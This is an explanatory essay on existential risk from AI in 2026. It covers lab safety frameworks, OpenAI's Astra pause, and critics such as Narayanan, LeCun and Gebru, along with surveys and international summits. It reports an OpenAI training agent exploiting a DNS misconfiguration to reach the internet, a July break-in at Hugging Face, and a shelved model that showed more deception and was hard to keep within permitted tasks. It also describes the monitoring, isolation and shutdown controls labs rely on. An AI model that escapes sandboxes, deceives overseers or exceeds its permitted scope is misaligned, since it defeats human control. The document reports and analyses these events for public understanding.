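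OpenAI had not fully automated its research by September. According to Fortune (2026), it reported that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Three days earlier, Pachocki had said that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The two positions are compatible only if people stay involved in the self-improvement process, and it is unclear how much they would still have to do.

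Much of what people mean by loss of control falls under a weaker part of the framework. OpenAI lists the ability to survive and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests and to undermine safeguards as "Research Categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way. One reason is that it tracks only dangers it can measure. This is sensible for a testing programme, but it leaves some of the dangers that worry Pachocki most with the least developed rules. OpenAI did see the connection with hacking, and warned in 2025 that a model able to get round sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. That describes the events of July 2026 quite well. The framework has no category for a company or government using AI to dominate others.

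At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and makes recommendations, but the same leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Outside testing takes place if OpenAI considers it warranted and if it is available and feasible.

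OpenAI can also change the rules. Its advisory group reviews proposed changes and its leadership decides, as it does on everything else. Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly in response to a rival, but competing developers could still openly lower theirs a long way.

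OpenAI has less freedom over its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires.

### Astra and the pause of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned about the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the newest model it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

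Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was on sale by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier.

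OpenAI probably kept to the text of its framework. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, and it had introduced several. According to Lehane, it monitored everything Astra did, including its chains of thought, and made the model pass an alignment test before staff could use it widely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, so it was a substantive measure. But OpenAI itself decided what would be sufficient and then judged that it had done enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time. In 2025 it had expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite only when a model was about to become Critical.

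Who was left to apply the rules is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The September escape and "Managing frontier AI risk"

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot while working on a search task, although it was not supposed to have internet access. It had found and used a fault in the configuration of the DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The new monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers,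 日本時事新聞 reports.

This escape was much less serious than the one in July, and the response was much better. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff on call had seen an alarm and let the test continue. In September, they stopped their best models for eleven days because of questions to a chatbot.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find the holes first. Even so, the company accepts that a more capable model might get through, according to a Chinese report by 凤凰网, *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

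A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September, most of the delay was between the alarm and the halt, and a faster switch does not help while people are still deciding what to do. The more useful change is that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

At the second stage, employees use the model for their own work. It can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, since a misbehaving model could directly affect the systems it uses to build and run its models. So before a model leaves isolation, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. At the third stage, public release, misuse by customers becomes a larger concern, and OpenAI adds outside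 testing for its most capable models.

A safety review decides whether a model moves from one stage to the next. The reviewers work for OpenAI and are supervised by a board committee. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. On 28 September, OpenAI had proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI doubts that it can be as rigorous for AI.

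### A shelved model and three dismissals

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed more deception and was hard to keep within the tasks it had permission to do.

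This is the best evidence that OpenAI's tests can change its decisions. No outsider had been harmed and OpenAI could have released the model with a warning, whereas any company might pause for repairs after a security failure. The commercial sacrifice was limited, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but delaying a faulty product for a month or two is what a safety process is meant to do.

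On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

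Both accounts could be partly true. Some of OpenAI's secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the company must limit what employees tell outsiders. Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot know whether the three researchers crossed those limits. But the effect on other employees does not depend on whether they did. Outside evaluators see only what a company shows them, and they learn what to ask for partly by talking to its staff. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, independent evaluation of OpenAI becomes weaker, even if the company had good grounds to dismiss them.

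### Anthropic and the promise it withdrew

Anthropic's leaders speak about disaster more openly than most. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay Dario Amodei published in January 2026, discusses AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI to kill on a large scale, and governments or companies that use it to seize power. It also covers economic upheaval and effects that nobody has foreseen. Amodei does not think catastrophe is inevitable. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

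Some of Amodei's employees have been blunter, among them Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, and the colleague who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent is not comparable, because it is the chance of things going very badly, which could happen without everyone dying. Neither figure comes from a model that others could check, but both are evidence of what people inside the company believe. Coxon at least had little to gain from promoting Anthropic's products when he was leaving.

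AI company staff may stay in their jobs even if they think there is a one in ten chance that their industry will kill everyone. Anthropic's standard justification is that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, and that the world is safer with careful developers among the leaders. This argument is coherent, but it can be used to justify almost anything except falling behind, and it has visibly influenced the company's safety framework.

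Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protection each required. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI recounts. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and, Time magazine reported, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what others did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its announcement calls the policy a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

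The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry. These are separate from Anthropic's own commitments, which are chiefly to publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, with rules for external review. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors. The policy changes often, going from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

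Anthropic now promises more disclosure and less restraint. Its defenders can argue that this is more honest, since a promise to stop is worth little if everyone expects the company to drop it under pressure. Critics can reply that the company did drop it, just as its models were becoming capable enough for the promise to matter. Whatever the merits of the new policy, I find the critics' point about trust hard to answer.

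Amodei's September 2026 essay follows from the new policy. He had given up the promise to stop alone, so he asked developers to coordinate the pace of their work. Later that month, he and Altman both took that case to the UN Security Council.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind publishes fewer and drier warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company, gives existential risks that permanently destroy humanity as clear examples of severe harm. It leaves society to decide which lesser harms count as severe. The paper concentrates on misuse and on AI that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes, and sets aside harms that arise from the interaction of many people and organisations, with no single one at fault.

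The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, and the acceleration of AI research. The company also describes how it would handle a model that might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down, so it addresses loss of control more clearly than OpenAI's 2025 rules do. When a model nears a threshold, the company draws up a response, which internal councils review.

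Google DeepMind presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it thus reserves some room to do less if competitors do less. Their argument is reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves little if another releases the same capability a month later. But these clauses make the frameworks weakest in the situation people fear most, a close race between companies with dangerous models.

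### Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft

Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI escaping human control. Meta's leaders also did not sign the statement on extinction. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", but most of the letter was about the benefits of giving everyone a personal superintelligence.

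SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the widest gap between what its head says and what its AI developer has put in writing. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and has repeatedly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 covered loss of control, but one of its main criteria for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check a numerical standard, but this one was so low that meeting it would reassure hardly anyone.

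Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The company says little about extinction specifically, although Mustafa Suleyman has argued for a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute compares the companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including its safety framework, its handling of present harms and its plans for existential safety. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The panel complained that companies were trying to build superintelligence without a credible plan for controlling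 it.

These grades predate the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's new policy, so they are a poor guide to how the companies now compare. The method also has a more lasting limit, which is that a company that does good work in private will score worse than one that documents mediocre work well. The grades also depend on the judgement of a few experts chosen by an institute that wants superintelligence prohibited. The low marks for existential safety are still worth taking seriously, because the companies largely accept the criticism. Pachocki, for example, has said that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring.

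Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, took a narrower approach, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Such scoring is more precise about what companies have promised but cannot show whether they keep their promises, so both exercises are best read alongside the companies' conduct.

### Do developers warn of disaster because it pays?

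Many people suspect that these warnings serve the companies that issue them. The charge takes two forms, and they need different answers.

One view is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and customers and investors want power. Siddiqui treats OpenAI's caution with similar suspicion. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. The company was short of computing capacity at the time, and a company gives up less by pausing when it already lacks the capacity for everything it wants to do.

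The charge that developers' warnings are advertising fits vague statements about enormous power much better than it fits specific admissions of failure. OpenAI has reported that its best method for spotting misbehaviour is becoming less reliable, and that one of its models failed its alignment tests. A company that wanted to impress customers would be unlikely to announce either. The charge also doesn't explain why professors with no product to sell, and employees who resign, give similar warnings.

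The other form of the objection is that developers want regulation because it would shut out competitors. Licences, audits and reporting duties cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, and the large one can afford them. Lehane anticipates this objection and wants mandatory national rules only for the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, with startups and small developers exempt. He also writes that public rules should reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely regulate themselves.

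If legislators wrote the exemption as he describes it, the rules would mostly burden OpenAI and its closest rivals. They would affect a small company only when it approached the frontier, which is also when it would start to threaten the leaders. The outcome would depend on the details, and large companies have more lobbyists to shape them. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In September it supported four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

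When leading developers propose agreements with one another, their motives are also hard to judge. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports across countries. A later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities until developers show that their safeguards work, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the exact limit. Competitors who agree to slow down together would look like a cartel in most industries, but a shared limit would also let weaker companies catch up, so a leader who proposes one is not obviously protecting its position.

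A company's motives are a poor guide to whether its warning is true, since it can benefit from calling its product dangerous and still be right. Suspicion of those motives is more useful as a reason not to let developers define the danger, set the standard and judge their own compliance, which is roughly what current frameworks allow. OpenAI now asks for mandatory rules and independent verification. Until these exist, its chief executive makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and only its board can overrule him.

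## Researchers who reject or play down the existential risk argument

Some researchers think the warnings about existential risk are wrong or get far too much attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to keep control of it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks present methods cannot produce an AI capable of taking over. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object that talk of extinction serves the AI companies that repeat it and hides the harm those companies already do. The first two arguments are predictions about AI, while Gebru and Bender's objection is mainly about how such talk affects politics, which researchers can partly test.

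### Narayanan and Kapoor on "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

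Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. After researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an AI code editor as an example of a product and individuals building simple apps as an example of early adoption. Each stage can slow AI's spread, and a better model removes only the first delay. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors, which took decades.

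Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as AI is adopted, people and organisations decide what it is allowed to do, and a growing share of human work consists of supervising it. In their view, intelligence alone gives a system no power over the world. Somebody has to put it in charge of something important, and will usually want evidence that it is reliable first. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

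If AI is a normal technology, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, defences against it should resemble those against other technologies. An email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so protection against misuse does not have to be built into the model. Their general remedy is resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting the best models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

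Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. This limits how far their essay can answer people who worry about extinction, most of whom fear something worse than the median. Someone could accept their whole account as the most likely one and still put a 10 per cent chance on disaster. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need their further claim that AI will not suddenly accelerate its own development, and they assert this more than they argue for it.

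*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. Theahura sees no reason why it should not, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train a model on the recordings. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks some human skill is permanently safe, but it barely addresses how quickly hospitals, courts or armies would hand over their work, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay.

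The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for them. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the more capable of the two models, so the long lag between invention and adoption offered no protection. The incident is more consistent with the advice about resilience, because Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems and dealt with it without knowing whose it was.

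Narayanan has since made his claim more conditional. In July 2026 he told a large machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. The essay had rejected scenarios of very fast progress unconditionally. In the published version of the talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He published it three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it does not address the incident. His argument is mainly about jobs, and a laboratory milestone could be dangerous without making anyone unemployed.

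Evidence on whether AI can do AI research gave him some support that summer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted what would hold the agents back if they failed, and seven chose creativity and judgement. But two questions are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

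The speed of progress matters to both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, asked experts about different futures. Their forecasts implied that AI was about five times as likely to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of humanity if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report, says that optimists and pessimists both explained this by saying that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a slow transition would be much safer, but their opponents mostly doubt that it will be slow.

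### Yann LeCun on present methods

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for neural network research that underlies today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun told Fortune that he does not worry about it "at all".

Yann LeCun considers it impossible for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and rule over people, because progress happens gradually and in many fields. He gave his reasons at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. In his view, it learns from recorded information and does not understand the physical world well enough to act in it as people do. He said that would take a new kind of system that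 perceives its surroundings and predicts what to do next.

In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. In their view, a machine that never had to compete for food or mates would have no reason to seek power unless someone built that drive into it.

The argument about motives rebuts the film scenario in which a machine comes to resent its masters, but not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument that a system could resist being switched off without any urge to dominate.

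His argument about ability is stronger, but the exception he makes for mathematics and software is large. On 6 October, less than a week before he spoke, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results produced by AI. The mathematician Klainerman cites the announcement in his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming, so a system that was good at little else could still speed up the development of its successors. Breaking into computers is also a software skill. An AI that cannot load a dishwasher might therefore still be dangerous. It would presumably depend on people for a long time to run power stations and chip factories, though, which is a real obstacle to a takeover.

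Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI, were "leaky and horribly designed".

This is probably true of the July break-in, in which staff ignored an alarm, but it is less reassuring about future incidents. Another OpenAI agent got out in September through a different fault, after the company had tightened its monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that a more capable model might defeat its defences. LeCun also argued in Seoul against slowing down, saying that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft once it had proper safety standards. Jets are safe because regulators certify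 them before they carry passengers and independent investigators examine every crash. AI has little of this oversight so far. If his comparison is right, it supports building a similar system for AI.

Others interpret the same year very differently. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". LeCun and Christiano are both experts on how these systems learn, so expertise alone does not explain their disagreement.

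LeCun attributes concern about existential risk partly to psychology. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, which he traced to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long been concerned with AI risk. He also called Dario Amodei "deluded". Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, gave a similar explanation to the French newspaper Libération. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term and described the young staff who resign from AI companies as naive people who have never built real products. That description hardly fits Hinton, Bengio or Christiano. Jordan's more substantial complaint is that such talk does great harm to technological development and to young people when it dominates discussion of AI (Cerf 2026, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.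 LeCun has motives of his own, since his new company, AMI Labs, exists to build an alternative to the language models he criticises.

### Gebru, Bender and the charge of distraction

Gebru and Bender co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a well-known 2021 paper that used the name for large language models because they recombine text without understanding it. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in March 2023, they responded within days, with their coauthors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four wrote that AI companies were already causing harm by exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and make clear when material is machine-made.

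Gebru and Bender's deeper objection is that describing AI as an agent, as people who worry about a future superintelligence do all the time, lets companies avoid responsibility. If a report says that an AI "escaped" or "decided" to attack, readers may forget that a company built it, chose to run it and could have been more careful. The Wire published a related argument that a company gives up much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by repairing the harm it is doing now.

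The usual reply is that people can worry about both, and that many of the remedies are the same. Disclosure, outside audits and legal liability would help against both biased software and a model that hides its intentions. The two camps' demands have moved closer together since 2023. The Future of Life Institute now asks for criminal liability for executives, which puts the responsibility where Gebru and Bender want it. Their statement lists concentrated power as a harm, and people who warn of existential risk also name it as a danger.

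However, the remedies sometimes differ. A bill about biological weapons does not help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, and a legislature has limited time to address both problems.

Criticism continued after the incidents of 2026. On 10 September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He accepted that AI poses many real risks and is already doing harm, but wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. He also defended Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, against personal attacks. He thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the AI companies believe, but much less so to say whether they are right. This useful distinction applies to most of the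 alarming numbers that employees have given. Marcus's claim does not rule out extinction after 2030, so it contradicts Coxon's timetable more than the general argument.

When developers called for a slowdown that month, EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Some critics consider even Narayanan and Kapoor too accommodating. Watters (2026) also rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

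### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about existential risk make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them afterwards to get a better result.

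Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about its present effects, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about its benefits. They then asked the participants how concerned they were about various dangers. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, those who had just read about catastrophe should have been less concerned about bias and misinformation.

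The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than existential ones to begin with. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

When announcing the paper, Hoes called concern about extinction "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises the phrase as inappropriate but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. The commentary also says that people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false, which goes further than the experiments justify.

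Survey participants can rate every danger as very serious, but an editor with one front page or a committee with room for one hearing has to choose. Gebru and Bender's complaint is largely about editors, legislators and research funders, whom the experiments did not include. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through months of coverage like that of September 2026. To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to count newspaper articles, hearings or grants. They would then have to work out what journalists and legislators would otherwise have done with the time, which is the more difficult step.

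Polling from October 2026 is at least consistent with the experiments. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that after a month of constant news about extinction, Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

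Warnings of extinction may be less effective than other messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They published this ten months before Coxon's resignation, so they may have underestimated the effect of a vivid warning from an insider.

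### How many AI researchers expect extinction

The standard source on what AI researchers believe is still a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field repeatedly. The group invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. In one question, the group asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the strict definition of existential risk.

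*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The median was also 5 per cent in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the arrival of capable chatbots had not changed it.

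Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take part in the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. His refusal also illustrates a problem with the sample. If researchers who find the subject silly ignore the invitation, those who respond will be more worried than the field as a whole. Self-selection can have a very large effect. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question before the event started.

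According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group paid respondents to raise the response rate, had test subjects think aloud while answering, and put similar questions in several ways because it knew that wording affects the answers. A narrower question, about people failing to control advanced AI and thereby causing extinction or disempowerment, produced a median of 10 per cent, twice that of the general question, even though a specific route to disaster cannot be more likely than disaster by any route. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many were expressing a degree of worry rather than a calculated probability. The survey is good evidence that a large share of researchers do not dismiss the danger, but its median of 5 per cent is a poor guide to how likely the danger is.

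Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The survey is a fair correction to the claim that the field is preoccupied with extinction, but it does not show that researchers consider extinction impossible. A researcher who puts a 5 per cent chance on extinction can consistently be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening.

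All these answers predate the incidents of 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 figures in November to compare researchers with 241 AI models. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably echo published polls of experts. The same month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer policy survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, a position that does not require expecting extinction.

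Klainerman lists several researchers at AI companies who have given figures much higher than 5 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Journalists quote such people because their estimates are high, so the list is not evidence of the average estimate at those companies.

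University researchers have a particular reason to be more reserved. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended a meeting on AI safety in October 2026 recalls that earlier generations of AI researchers ruined the field's reputation with promises they could not keep, and that their successors learned to avoid speculation. The academic now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues would confidently say AI will not manage soon. Some of these colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but otherwise seem to live as they did before.

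## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Since November 2023, governments have held four summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Researchers can leave a disagreement about extinction open, but governments at a summit have to find wording they all accept. The agreed texts are not binding, and none of them mentions extinction. At the first two summits, governments described severe harm from the most capable models in some detail, but by the fourth the text no longer mentioned it.

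| Summit | Endorsed by | Who stayed out | Strongest wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the countries attending | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain | None |
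| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No leading AI power | None |

Counts for Paris and New Delhi vary a little. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 61 countries for Paris, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations for New Delhi.

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's government called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The participants defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

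The key sentence in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments said such harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Four of the declaration's ten paragraphs deal mainly with frontier AI, and the rest cover subjects such as fairness, privacy and help for developing countries.

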